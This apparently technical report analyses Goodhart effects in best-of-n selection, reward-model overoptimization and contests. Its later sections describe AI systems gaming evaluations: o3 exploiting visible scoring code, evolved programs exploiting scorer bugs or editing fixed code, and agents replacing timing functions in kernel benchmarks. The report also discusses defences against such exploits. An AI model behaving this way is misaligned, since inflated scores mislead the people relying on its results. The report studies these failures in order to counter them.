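In the uniform case, which matches the theory's assumptions most closely, all 24 declines in quality came from the four heaviest-tailed versions of Student's t, and each version showed a decline at all six correlations. A more accurate test delayed and reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. With the heaviest tail, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the best pool size only from 12 to 32 and reduced the later loss from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of quality.

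The version with 30 degrees of freedom showed no fall even at 512 candidates, although the theorem implies that it must eventually return to the average. Someone with only these simulations would have grouped it with the normal distribution.

### Weak, strong and benign Goodhart

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, reached similar conclusions by asking whether score and quality are still correlated among the top scorers. They call the effect weak if the correlation falls to about zero, so that further selection is useless, and strong if it becomes negative.

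A property of power laws explains how the correlation can be negative even when the errors are independent of quality. When a power-law error exceeds some large value, the average excess is proportional to that value. A poor candidate needs a larger error than a good one to pass the threshold, so the poor candidates that pass tend to overshoot it by more. Among candidates above the threshold, the highest scores therefore tend to belong to the worse ones.

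The Goodhart effect can begin under mild selection or only under extreme selection. When quality is bounded and error follows a power law, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that the effect can start once the share of candidates kept falls below the ratio of the error's standard deviation to that of quality. By this rule, safely choosing the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995 between score and quality over the whole pool. But in an example where quality also follows a power law, with a lighter tail than the error, the strong Goodhart effect appeared only when the chooser kept about one candidate in four million.

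Majka and El-Mhamdi later dropped the assumption that error is independent of quality, and defined the weak, strong and benign forms by what happens to average quality. Catastrophic Goodhart would count as weak by their definitions, because quality returns to the pool's average instead of falling to its minimum. Only errors that depend on quality can produce the strong form.

Even normal distributions can produce this failure. Suppose the error's standard deviation is twice that of quality and the two have a correlation of −0.8. Each extra point of score then predicts a third of a point less quality, however high the score. This is easy to catch because score and quality are negatively correlated across the whole pool, so a check on a few dozen ordinary candidates would probably reveal it.

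Other kinds of dependence are much harder to notice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error has zero mean and the same variance at every level of quality, but a heavier tail at lower quality. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the selected candidates falls without limit. It is therefore not enough to check that a test is unbiased and equally noisy for good and bad candidates.

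### When poor candidates have the noisiest scores

A simpler danger is that poor candidates have more variable errors than good ones. Suppose a good candidate has quality 10 and normal errors with a standard deviation of 5, while a poor one has quality 0 and errors with a standard deviation of 10. A score of 20 is two standard deviations above either candidate's quality, and is twice as likely to come from the good one. A score of 30 is four standard deviations above the good candidate's quality but only three above the poor one's, and is about 17 times as likely to come from the poor one.

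Gui and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general for normal errors. If one level of quality has the largest error variance, the winner's expected quality approaches that level as the pool grows. This happens because, far out in the tail, a difference in the spread of errors affects the odds in proportion to the square of the score, while a difference in quality affects them only in proportion to the score itself. If that level is below the pool's average, picking the top scorer from a large enough pool gives a worse result on average than picking at random.

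Twelve further simulations tested this by making the noise for the worst candidates either about seven times as large as for the best, or about a seventh as large. When the best candidates had the noisiest scores, larger pools always helped. When the worst candidates had the noisiest scores, the winner's quality eventually fell as the pool grew in four of the six simulations. In the most extreme one, quality peaked at 4 candidates, and by 512 the winner was clearly worse than a random pick. In the other two, score and quality had correlations of 0.9 and 0.95, and the decline would have come only in larger pools than those tested.

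One of the four failing tests still put two candidates in the right order 83% of the time. That figure comes mostly from comparisons between ordinary candidates, so it can be high even when the top-ranked candidates are mostly poor.

A chooser could accidentally create this situation by giving short tests to weak-looking algorithms and long tests to promising ones. Shrinking each score according to its precision would deal with this, but it requires knowing which scores are noisy, which is easy when test length causes the noise but hard when a grader is less consistent about bad work.

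### Extremal Goodhart

Garrabrant's example of extremal Goodhart has no random measurement error. Score U and quality V are normally distributed and positively correlated, but only candidates inside the disc U² + V² < B can exist. (Garrabrant calls the bound n, which this report uses for the size of the pool.) As the pool grows, the winner at first has both a high score and high quality, but eventually it approaches the rightmost point of the disc, where U = √B and V = 0. Garrabrant's text gives U = B at that point, but a point on the edge with V = 0 must satisfy U² = B.

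Suppose B is 9, U and V each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8 before the boundary is imposed. The boundary removes only about 3% of the candidates. Average quality is 0.8 at a score of 1, peaks at about 1.45 at a score of 2.1, and falls to 0.85 at a score of 2.8. About one candidate in 130 scores above 2.1, and about one in 90,000 scores above 2.8.

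This example also shows how extremal Goodhart differs from regressional Goodhart. Among ordinary candidates, quality averages 0.8 times the score. In the normal case without a boundary, this rule would hold at every score, and the winner would disappoint only someone who took the score at face value. With the boundary, the rule predicts a quality of 2.24 at a score of 2.8, far above the true 0.85. No correction based on ordinary candidates can fix this estimate, because the relationship between score and quality is different at high scores.

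Heavy-tailed independent errors blur this distinction. Thomas and Kwa classify them as regressional, because the winner is simply a candidate with a large error. But a rule fitted to ordinary candidates also fails when errors are heavy-tailed. Someone deciding how large a pool to use mainly needs to know whether Q falls near the top, and both mechanisms can make it fall.

The fitted model from *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, which predicted the most benefit from a worthless treatment, is another extremal case. Treatments range from 0 to 1. The true benefit rises linearly from 0 to its maximum near 1, then drops to 0 at 1. A straight line fitted through the origin describes most of this range well, so the model predicts that the treatment at 1 is the best.

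The quantile identity shows the effect of pool size. If the maximum benefit is set to 1 and placed at 0.99, the predictions have a typical error of about 0.06 and a correlation of 0.98 with the true benefit. In this example, the chooser draws n treatments at random and keeps the one with the highest prediction.

| Treatments in the pool | Predicted benefit of the winner | True benefit of the winner |
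|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

The best pool has about 15 treatments, and picking the top scorer from a pool of more than about 160 is worse than picking at random. Fitting the model to more data wouldn't help, because the error comes from using a straight line.

The same paper simulates a more realistic case, in which an algorithm assigns refugees to cities to improve their chances of finding work. The researchers built the data so that no assignment could do better than a random one. The usual method, which uses a predictive model to choose an assignment and the same kind of model to evaluate it, still produced estimated employment gains of around 60%, similar to the 22 to 75% in published studies of real refugees.

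El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a pool of 100,000 recommendation algorithms that adjust what they show a user according to the user's answers. The test underestimated how far past recommendations would change the user's tastes, but its scores still had a 0.8 correlation with true quality. The top-scoring algorithm scored 61,099 but had a true quality of 986, while the best algorithm in the pool had a true quality of 56,539. They say that such a simple simulation is not compelling evidence about real systems. It does show that a large pool can make a moderately flawed test fail almost completely.

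### Experiments with reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure this kind of decline carefully in language models, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied *reward models*, which learn from comparisons between answers to predict which answers people prefer. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its "gold" rating as the true quality. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its judgments and used the proxy's rating as the score in best-of-n.

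As n grew, the proxy's rating of the winner kept rising, while the gold rating rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the gold rating with the formula

gold rating = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Here d² is the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far selection has moved the distribution of answers from the original. It is about 6 for a pool of 1,000 and 10 for a pool of 60,000. The formula was chosen using pools of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for pools of up to 60,000. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, led to better gold ratings.

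According to the formula, the gold rating peaks when d = α/(2β). d grows slowly with n, so a modest improvement in the proxy can allow a far larger pool. If the peak is at 100 answers, halving β moves it to about five million.

If the proxy's rating were the gold rating plus independent normal noise, and gold ratings were also normal, the gold rating could only have risen. Because it fell, Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise had some other distribution or another form of Goodhart was at work. They couldn't tell which from the experiment.

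Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the study with newer models and asked how much selection a given amount of training data can support. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers. In their theoretical model, the chooser has no information about any other answer, so the winner can't be better on average than the best of those 2M. The possible gain therefore grows at most with the square root of the logarithm of M, and making the pool much larger than the number of relevant answers in the training data brings no further gain. A formula of this form fitted their experiments closely, with R² between 97% and 99%. Under this formula, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the maximum gain by only about 40%.

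### How often real pools fail

Gui and colleagues looked for declines in a public collection of answers whose correctness was known. It contained 32 answers to each question from four language models, on five tasks: mathematics, science, general knowledge, following instructions and writing short Python programs. Thirteen reward models rated the answers, giving 65 combinations of task and reward model.

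In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of answers by score were at least as accurate as the average answer. The six exceptions all involved Python programs. One reward model did best with a pool of 2 and lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy by a pool of 32. Three others lowered accuracy as soon as there was more than one answer to choose from, with losses between 7.6 and 17.1 points. For the remaining two, the loss was too small to be certain.

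Most of these failures were visible outside the extreme tail. The three reward models that did harm from the start rated incorrect programs above correct ones more often than not, so an ordinary accuracy check would have caught them. Across all 65 combinations, such a check was almost as good as looking at the top scorers for predicting where a smaller pool would help. The incorrect programs at the top were usually polished. They were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs and more likely to include documentation and have no syntax errors.

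A separate experiment used 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. With each of four reward models that saw both the question and the answer, accuracy showed no clear decline as the pool grew. When one of these models saw only the answer, accuracy peaked at a pool size of 4 and was 6 points lower at 256. Putting a placeholder where the question had been mostly removed the decline, so the unfamiliar format was probably part of the cause.

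These results are encouraging for small pools but provide little evidence about large ones. Gao and colleagues used pools hundreds of times larger, and a flaw that affects one answer in 10,000 would almost never appear in a pool of 32 answers.

The Python results also depended on which model wrote the programs. The reward model that did best with a pool of 2 worked well on programs by Llama 3, where the top-scoring eighth were 13 points more accurate than average. With the same reward model and pool size, the top-scoring eighth of programs by Claude 3 Haiku were 12.7 points less accurate than average, and accuracy fell by 17.8 points between the best pool size and a pool of 32.

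## Pools that mix sound and flawed candidates

The results for Python programs showed that whether a scorer works can depend on what is in the pool. A candidate is *sound* if it owes its score to quality and ordinary luck, and *flawed* if it owes its score to a fault in the test. A *mixed pool* contains both, usually with far more sound candidates than flawed ones. A candidate can be flawed by accident. If a bug makes a scheduling program drop most of its jobs, the program finishes early, and a test that measures only the finishing time will rank it first. With heavy-tailed luck, any candidate might receive a huge error, but in a mixed pool the huge errors are confined to the small group of flawed candidates.

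### One faulty candidate in a thousand

In the earlier example, algorithms answer about 70% of 400 questions correctly, and true quality has a standard deviation of 2 points. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 has a fault that gives it a score of 100%, although its true quality is 50%, or 20 points below average. The fault adds only 0.05 points to the average error across all possible candidates, so someone who checked the test's average accuracy would not notice it.

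A faulty candidate wins whenever the pool contains one, which has probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. Otherwise the winner has the same true lead, L(n), as in a sound pool. The winner's expected lead over an average sound candidate is therefore

0.999ⁿ · L(n) − 20 · (1 − 0.999ⁿ).

| Candidates | Chance that the winner is faulty | Winner's lead in a sound pool | Winner's expected lead in the mixed pool |
|---|---|---|---|
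| 10 | 1% | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 25 | 2.5% | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.3 | −11.1 |

On average, picking the top scorer works best with about 25 candidates and does worse than picking at random with more than about 160. These averages combine two very different outcomes. With 100 candidates, about nine choosers in ten get an algorithm 3.3 points better than average and see nothing wrong, while the other one in ten gets an algorithm 20 points worse than average.

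Ordinary shrinkage still leaves the faulty candidate in first place. Multiplying its lead over the average by the reliability of 0.43 gives an estimated quality of 83%. A chooser who knew about the fault would estimate 50%, because a sound candidate would have to be about ten standard deviations above the average to score 100%.

Reducing the share of faulty candidates helps more than reducing the harm they do, as the next table shows. "Cost" is how far a faulty candidate's true quality is below the average.

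| Faulty share | Cost | Best pool size | Expected lead at that size | Expected lead with 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 points | 25 | 2.0 | −11.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 points | 90 | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 points | 190 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

When a faulty candidate wins, the chooser gets its low quality and also loses the lead over the average that a sound winner would have had. Reducing the shortfall, meaning how far faulty candidates fall below average, doesn't recover that lead. Even if faulty candidates were exactly average, the best pool size would be only about 130, because they would keep displacing good winners. Small changes to the share of faulty candidates and to their shortfall have similar effects. Doubling the share lowers the best pool size from 25 to 14, and doubling the shortfall lowers it to 15.

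The chooser will rarely know what share of the candidates is flawed. To be 95% sure that the share is below one in 1,000, they would have to inspect about 3,000 randomly chosen candidates and find no flaw in any of them.

### Two groups competing for the top score

In the example, every flawed candidate scores higher than every sound one. More often the two groups' scores overlap. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse this case for answers that are either correct or incorrect. The winner is either the top-scoring sound candidate or the top-scoring flawed one, whichever scores higher. If a share p of the candidates is sound, a pool of n contains about np sound candidates and n(1 − p) flawed ones, so the outcome depends on how fast each group's top score rises as the group grows.

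Going from one candidate to two makes a sound winner more likely if a sound candidate outscores a flawed one more than half the time. With normally distributed scores, this happens when the sound group has the higher average. In very large pools, the group with the wider spread wins regardless of the averages, as in the earlier case of poor candidates with noisy scores. If the spreads are equal, the group with the higher average wins. This gives four patterns, depending on which group has the higher average and which has the wider spread.

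| Sound group's average | Sound group's spread | Chance of a sound winner as the pool grows |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Wider | Rises towards 100% |
| Lower | Wider | Falls, then rises towards 100% |
| Higher | Narrower | Rises, then falls towards zero |
| Lower | Narrower | Falls towards zero |

The third pattern is the dangerous one, because a trial with a small pool would suggest that the test works. Yano and colleagues estimate roughly when it reverses. The highest of n normal draws with average μ and standard deviation σ is about μ + σ√(2 ln n). Setting this equal for the two groups and solving for n gives the *crossover size*:

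n* = exp( (difference of averages)² / (2 · (difference of spreads)²) ).

If the sound group's average is higher by 1, and the standard deviations are 1 for the sound group and 1.3 for the flawed one, the crossover size is n* = exp(1 / 0.18), or about 260. Reducing the flawed group's standard deviation to 1.2 raises the crossover size to about 270,000.

Yano and colleagues describe n* as a rough scale, not the exact best pool size, although they report that the two agree well in their simulations. In this example they agree poorly. If half of the candidates are sound, the chance of a sound winner peaks at about 71% in a pool of 15. It is still 64% with 260 candidates and falls to 50%, the same as a random pick, only with nearly 4,000.

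The formula also leaves out the share of candidates that are sound, since it assigns n members to each group. If 10% of the candidates in the example are sound, a flawed winner is more likely than a sound one at every pool size. If 90% are sound, a flawed winner becomes more likely only in pools of several million. The best pool size changes much less, from about 22 to about 11, because the same score gives the strongest evidence of soundness whatever the share.

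### Experiments with ten thousand answers per problem

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained a verifier, a model that estimates whether a solution to a school mathematics problem is correct, and used it to rank a language model's solutions. The accuracy of the top-ranked solution rose up to about 400 solutions per problem and then fell, which they attributed to incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly. They used 100 solutions per problem in most tests. They also tried choosing the final answer by a vote among the top-ranked solutions. This worked best with the top three to five of 100 solutions, and with about the top 30 of 3,200.

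Yano and colleagues used much more data per problem, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. The problems covered mathematics and programming, and they scored the answers with six reward models. To measure accuracy at each pool size n, they drew n of the 10,000 answers at random, kept the one with the highest score, and repeated this 1,000 times.

Correct answers had the higher average score in 89% of cases. In 71%, incorrect answers also had the wider spread, which is the condition for a rise followed by a fall. The fall may come far beyond any practical pool size, so the share of real pools in danger may be lower. On one set of school mathematics problems, a reward model's average figures imply a crossover at a pool size of about 22. For another reward model on harder problems, the spreads were so similar that the crossover size has more than forty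 digits.

Average accuracy can rise with pool size while selection gets steadily worse on a group of problems. With each of four reward models, accuracy averaged over all the problems kept rising as the pool grew to 8,192 answers. With Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, it rose from 33.5% with 32 answers to 39.5% with 8,192. On the problems where large pools did harm, accuracy with the same reward model fell from 15.7% to 4.9%.

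### Stopping without knowing which candidates are sound

The crossover formula needs the average and spread of each group, but a chooser normally can't tell which candidates belong to which group. Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that uses only the scores. As scores come in, the rule fits two overlapping normal distributions to them and treats the one with the higher average as the sound group. If the other group has the wider spread, the rule calculates n* and stops once the pool reaches that size, but never before 32 candidates.

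With a planned budget of 8,192 answers, the rule reduced sampling by 21 to 32%, depending on the reward model. Overall accuracy changed by between −0.1 and +0.7 percentage points. On the problems where large pools did harm, the rule raised accuracy by 2 to 6 points but recovered only part of the loss. With the Skywork model, accuracy on those problems was 4.9% without the rule and 8.6% with it, but would have been 15.7% if sampling had stopped at 32 answers. The rule seems most useful for saving computation.

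It would not have helped in the example with one faulty candidate in 1,000. Until a faulty candidate appears, the scores don't show that a second group exists. Once one appears, it has the highest score, so a rule that treats the higher-scoring group as sound would count it as the best sound candidate. Yano and colleagues discuss this mistake. In their data, incorrect answers had the higher average score in 11% of cases, and the combination in which stopping early does harm occurred in only 1.4%. Those figures come from reward models that usually score correct answers higher, so they may not apply well to a bug in a program's scoring code.

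### Programs that exploit the scoring code

An *evolutionary search* is an adaptive search in which a language model writes programs and then modifies the best ones. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) examined three such methods on five tasks. They ran each method 40 times on each task, producing 200 programs per run. For comparison, they also drew 8,000 programs per task independently, without evolution.

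On one task, programs had to schedule 300 database transactions as efficiently as possible. The best evolved program scored about five times as high as the best independent one, but it had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, and the scorer accepted the result. When Oved and colleagues counted only programs that scheduled all 300, the advantage of evolutionary search fell from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02.

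Only 3 of the 120 runs on this task (2.5%) ended with such a program. If every run had that chance independently, the best of 40 runs would be flawed 64% of the time. The best run was in fact flawed for two of the three methods. A researcher who followed the usual practice of reporting the best run would probably have reported an exploit, even though a typical run would probably have shown nothing wrong.

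Oved and colleagues found faults in the scorers for two other tasks, Cloudcast and PRISM. Cloudcast is about sending data cheaply between data centres, and PRISM is about scheduling requests to language models.

| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs whose best program did this | Effect on the reported best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | 3 of 300 transactions placed | 3 of 120 | Advantage fell from 5.06 to 1.02 once removed |
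| Cloudcast | A misreported price | 2 of 113 | Advantage fell from 1.08 to 1.05 once removed |
| Cloudcast | No data sent | 2 of 113 | Less than 0.1% |
| PRISM | 2% of requests served | 22 of 120 | None, because a separate check excluded them |

The most common exploit did no damage because the researchers could recognise it from the logs. The Cloudcast programs that sent no data were also harmless, because they never scored highest. A flawed candidate does damage only if it can outscore the best sound candidate and nobody catches it.

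An evolutionary search can also increase the share of flawed candidates as it runs, because it builds new programs from high scorers. In the worst transaction-scheduling run, the 69 highest-ranked distinct programs all exploited the same fault. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, a 2026 paper on programs that decide what a language model drops from its working memory, describes a similar problem. One evolved program changed code that was supposed to stay fixed, matched the score of a model that dropped nothing, and became the top scorer. By then the search had discarded the sound program that had previously scored highest, so the researchers went back and reported the sound program instead.

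### What determines the share of exploits

The same task can produce very different pools depending on which model writes the candidates and how much code it can change. When Oved and colleagues repeated the transaction-scheduling searches with another language model, they found no exploits among the 118 winning programs they checked. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a study of AI-driven research on computer systems, found that exploits were more frequent and more subtle when a model could rewrite a whole file than when it could make only small edits. Restricting edits leaves fewer ways to exploit flaws in a test, but it may also rule out some good programs.

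A pool may also contain more flawed candidates if whoever writes them can see the scoring code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks. METR suggests that this may be because o3 could see the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, but adds that the tasks may also have been harder. On one RE-Bench task, every run contained an exploit, so a smaller pool would not help because even a single candidate would be flawed.

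If 0.7% of runs were exploits, half of all pools of 100 runs would contain at least one. On HCAST, the effect on the winner would be smaller than this suggests, because scores can't exceed 1 and an exploit can only tie with an honest run that solves the task completely. METR also counted failed attempts to exploit a task, which would not win.

Tests of program speed usually have no such ceiling. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) scores agents on writing *kernels*, small programs that run on graphics processors. Its checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%, as exploits. The most common kind computed at lower precision than the task required, and another replaced the functions that measured running time. Ten unscreened submissions drawn independently from such a pool would include at least one exploit 79% of the time.

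Screening lowers the share of flawed candidates but may not lower it enough for a large pool. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) audited 453 fast kernels that had already passed a stricter set of hidden tests. Two language models examined each kernel. Both flagged the same six, and four of those, or 0.9% of the 453, were genuine exploits. At that rate, a pool of 100 screened kernels would contain at least one exploit 59% of the time. The audit doesn't show how often an exploit would have been the fastest kernel in the pool.

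### Checking the top scorer

A flawed candidate does harm only by winning, so the chooser can inspect candidates from the highest score down and stop at the first sound one. In the example with 1,000 candidates, this takes two inspections on average and raises the winner's expected lead from −11.1 points to 4.3, provided inspection always catches the fault. Oved and colleagues did something similar by re-running a program only when it would have become the new leader, which took about six re-runs per search instead of 200.

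An evolutionary search has to inspect programs before flawed ones produce descendants. The system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) has a second AI agent read each program that passes the test, and it excludes suspected exploits from the programs the search can build on.

A simpler method is to reject implausibly high scores. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reports that legitimate programs for the Cloudcast task scored at most about 0.01, while exploits typically scored above 0.015, so it discarded everything above 0.015. This filter would discard a real breakthrough, and it misses exploits that score only slightly better than legitimate programs. For example, the misreported price that Oved and colleagues found on the same task raised the apparent advantage only from 1.05 to 1.08.

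Careful inspection can also miss exploits. METR compared two ways of finding suspicious runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet: looking for unusually high scores and asking another model to read the transcripts. People then reviewed whatever either method flagged. Both methods found the same two exploits, the other model alone found two more, and the score check alone found one.

### Penalising unfamiliar candidates

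When nobody can inspect the winner, a chooser can lower the score of any candidate that looks unusual, on the grounds that a scorer is least reliable on things unlike those it learned from. This is *pessimistic selection*. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply it to language-model answers. They train a small network to predict a reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The network predicts poorly when an answer is unlike the ones in its training, and the size of its error becomes the penalty:

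adjusted score = score − λ · prediction error,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

They trained the network only on answers to GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, then tested pools of up to 512 answers on three sets of problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best pool size, then at 512 answers.

| Problems | Score alone | Score with penalty | Penalty alone |
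|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 / 71.5 | 82.6 / 81.1 | 81.3 / 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 13.6 / 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 / 1.7 | 18.5 / 11.0 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline and raised accuracy by 9.6 points with 512 answers. The paper also reports a 15.5% improvement, which is the relative gain of the best result with the penalty over the result without it at 512 answers. When each method used its best pool size, the penalty added 3.3 points. Measuring unfamiliarity with a network trained to predict random features, instead of the reward model's features, gave a best accuracy no higher than that of the reward model alone.

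On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model gave the best results. In large pools, the reward model did more harm than good, and the penalty helped by counteracting it. Some of the benefit also came from catching simple faults. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. The answer had not given its result in the required format, which a much simpler check could have detected.

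Every reward model Yu and colleagues tried on GSM8K became less accurate in large pools, so their experiments don't measure how much the penalty worsens selection when the scorer is sound. The example with 400 questions allows a rough estimate. Suppose the penalty varies as much as the scores do, is normally distributed, and is unrelated to quality or luck. Subtracting it then adds noise to the ranking, and the winner's true lead shrinks by 29%. Suppose also that the penalty is large enough to stop every faulty candidate from winning.

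| Candidates | Sound pool, no penalty | One in 1,000 faulty, no penalty | Either pool, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | −11.1 | 3.0 |

The penalty does more harm than the fault in a pool of 10, but in a pool of 100 the penalty helps if the fault exists and loses the chooser a point if it doesn't. A chooser who simply stopped at 25 candidates would expect a lead of 2.0 in the mixed pool, so the penalty is worth using only if they also use a larger pool.

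This drawback is greater if unfamiliar candidates tend to be better. Yu and colleagues prove that their method beats ordinary selection in a simplified model, but the model assumes that true quality depends only on familiar features, so being unusual can never make an answer better. That assumption is reasonable for school mathematics, where correct solutions usually resemble one another, but much less so in a search for new algorithms, where the best program in the pool may be unlike any earlier one.

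## Candidates that react to being selected

In some pools, some of the candidates or their makers know the selection method and act on that knowledge. By contrast, a scheduling program that drops most of its jobs may win a badly designed test, but it has no aims and would run the same way if nobody were choosing.

Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which introduced the four forms, attributes adversarial Goodhart to an agent with its own goal, W. The agent makes high values of U coincide with W, and they stop coinciding with V. The post's example is aspiring basketball players who lie about their height. In a pool of algorithms, the agent is usually the person or company that built a candidate, but it could be the candidate itself. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* suggests that many such cases are best described as principal-agent problems, in which someone relies on another party whose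 aims differ from their own.

A larger pool is more likely to contain such an agent. It can also make gaming more attractive to each maker and change how honest contestants behave.

### More rivals, more temptation

If one candidate in 1,000 has a hostile maker, a pool of 100 contains at least one such candidate 9.5% of the time, just as with accidental faults. A deliberate fault is harder to spot because its maker can aim for a plausible score. In the example with 400 questions, the average score is 70% and the best of 100 sound candidates scores about 77.6% on average. A maker who knows this can aim for 81%, which would beat all 100 about 98% of the time and would probably pass a filter that rejects implausible scores.

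To see how rivals affect the temptation to cheat, suppose all the makers have equally good algorithms and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors. One maker can secretly raise its score by one standard deviation of the error. If the chooser catches it, the only penalty is disqualification.

| Contestants | Chance of winning honestly | Chance of winning with the boost | Highest risk of being caught worth taking |
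|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 76% | 34% |
| 10 | 10% | 34% | 71% |
| 100 | 1% | 8% | 88% |

An honest maker in a large pool has little chance of winning, and so little to lose by gaming the score. That changes if gaming costs money or damages the maker's reputation. The boost from gaming adds 26 percentage points to the chance of winning against one rival but only 7 against 99, so a maker with a fixed cost has less reason to cheat in the larger pool, unless the prize is also larger.

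### A contest in which everyone can gamble

Contestants can respond to competition without cheating. Fang and Noe (2022), in *Less Competition, More Meritocracy?*, study contests in which people choose how much risk to take. In their model, which a 2018 draft sets out in full, strong and weak contestants compete for a fixed number of places, which go to the highest performers. Contestants care only about getting a place, and each knows their own type but not the others'. Each contestant's average performance is fixed, but they can choose any spread of results around it, as long as no result is below zero.

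Suppose only one contestant can win. Each contestant has a 20% chance of being strong, and strong contestants average 40 points while weak ones average 10. A weak contestant can *concede*, competing only with other weak contestants and winning only if nobody strong has entered. Or it can *challenge* the strong contestants by taking larger risks. For example, it can copy a strong contestant's strategy a quarter of the time and score zero otherwise, which keeps its average at 10.

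With three contestants, a weak contestant does better by conceding. Both its rivals are also weak 64% of the time, and it then wins one time in three, so its overall chance of winning is 21%. A strong contestant would win 81% of the time, so copying one a quarter of the time gives a weak contestant about a 20% chance. With four contestants, conceding wins only 13% of the time and copying would win 18%, so weak contestants start to challenge.

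Strong contestants then have to take risks too. If any range of scores offered a better chance of winning per point, contestants would move into it until the advantage disappeared. The chance of winning therefore becomes proportional to the score, up to the score that is certain to win. A strong contestant averages four times as many points as a weak one, so it is four times as likely to win, however many others take part. There are a quarter as many strong contestants as weak ones, so the winner is strong half the time.

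| Contestants | Chance of a strong winner if the strong always beat the weak | Chance of a strong winner with free risk-taking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 36% |
| 3 | 49% | 49% |
| 4 | 59% | 50% |
| 10 | 89% | 50% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 50% |

Fang and Noe prove that, for any number of places, adding contestants helps up to a threshold and then makes no difference. Beyond that threshold, the extra risk-taking exactly cancels the benefit of having more strong contestants.

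Beyond the threshold, adding contestants lowers the chance of a strong winner if the newcomers are less likely to be strong than the existing contestants. Suppose that wider advertising attracts 20 contestants instead of four but lowers each contestant's chance of being strong from 20% to 10%. If strong contestants always beat weak ones, the chance of a strong winner would rise from 59% to 88%. If contestants can freely choose how much risk to take, it would fall from 50% to 31%.

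### Why lower standards can help

Increasing the number of places makes gambling less attractive, because a weak contestant can get a place by beating only other weak ones. Fang and Noe give an example with eight contestants, each equally likely to be strong or weak, in which strong contestants average twice as much as weak ones. The chooser gains one point for each strong contestant selected and loses one for each weak one.

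| Places | Strong selected | Weak selected | Chooser's gain | Gain if the strong always beat the weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.91 |
| 5 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 2.63 |
| 6 | 3.96 | 2.04 | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| 7 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The chooser should offer four places when contestants don't take risks strategically, and six when they do. The sixth place goes to a weak contestant about 85% of the time, but with six places weak contestants stop challenging, and almost every strong contestant gets in.

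Someone who needs only one algorithm can't use this method directly, but they could draw the winner at random from a shortlist of the highest scorers. In the earlier example with 100 contestants, a random draw from the top ten would produce a strong winner half the time, as often as taking the top scorer. The draw reduces risk-taking but doesn't improve the winner. A cap on scores has the same effect, provided it is no lower than the strong contestants' average.

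The model's results also depend on how much better the strong contestants are. In an extension, contestants first work to raise their average performance, and each further improvement takes more effort than the last. Suppose strong contestants need a quarter of the effort weak ones need to reach the same level. They end up four times as good if the effort required rises with the square of performance, but only twice as good if it rises with the cube. When one contestant in five is strong, the chance that a strong one wins a large contest is 50% in the first case and 33% in the second. Contests should therefore be especially poor at finding the best maker in fields where improvement quickly gets harder for everyone.

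### Do people take the predicted risks?

*Winning ways* (Fang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) tested a related model with 336 students at Wuhan University. Each student placed 100 markers on scores from 0 to 50, with an average score of at most 9, and a computer drew one marker at random as the student's result. The students played 20 rounds in fixed groups and saw everyone's results after each round.

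The students took more risk when they had more rivals for a single main prize. Increasing the group from two to four raised the average standard deviation of the chosen scores from 6.2 to 9.2, while the model had predicted an increase from 5.2 to 10.2. They took less risk when most of them could win. With four contestants and equal prizes for everyone except the lowest scorer, the standard deviation was only 3.8.

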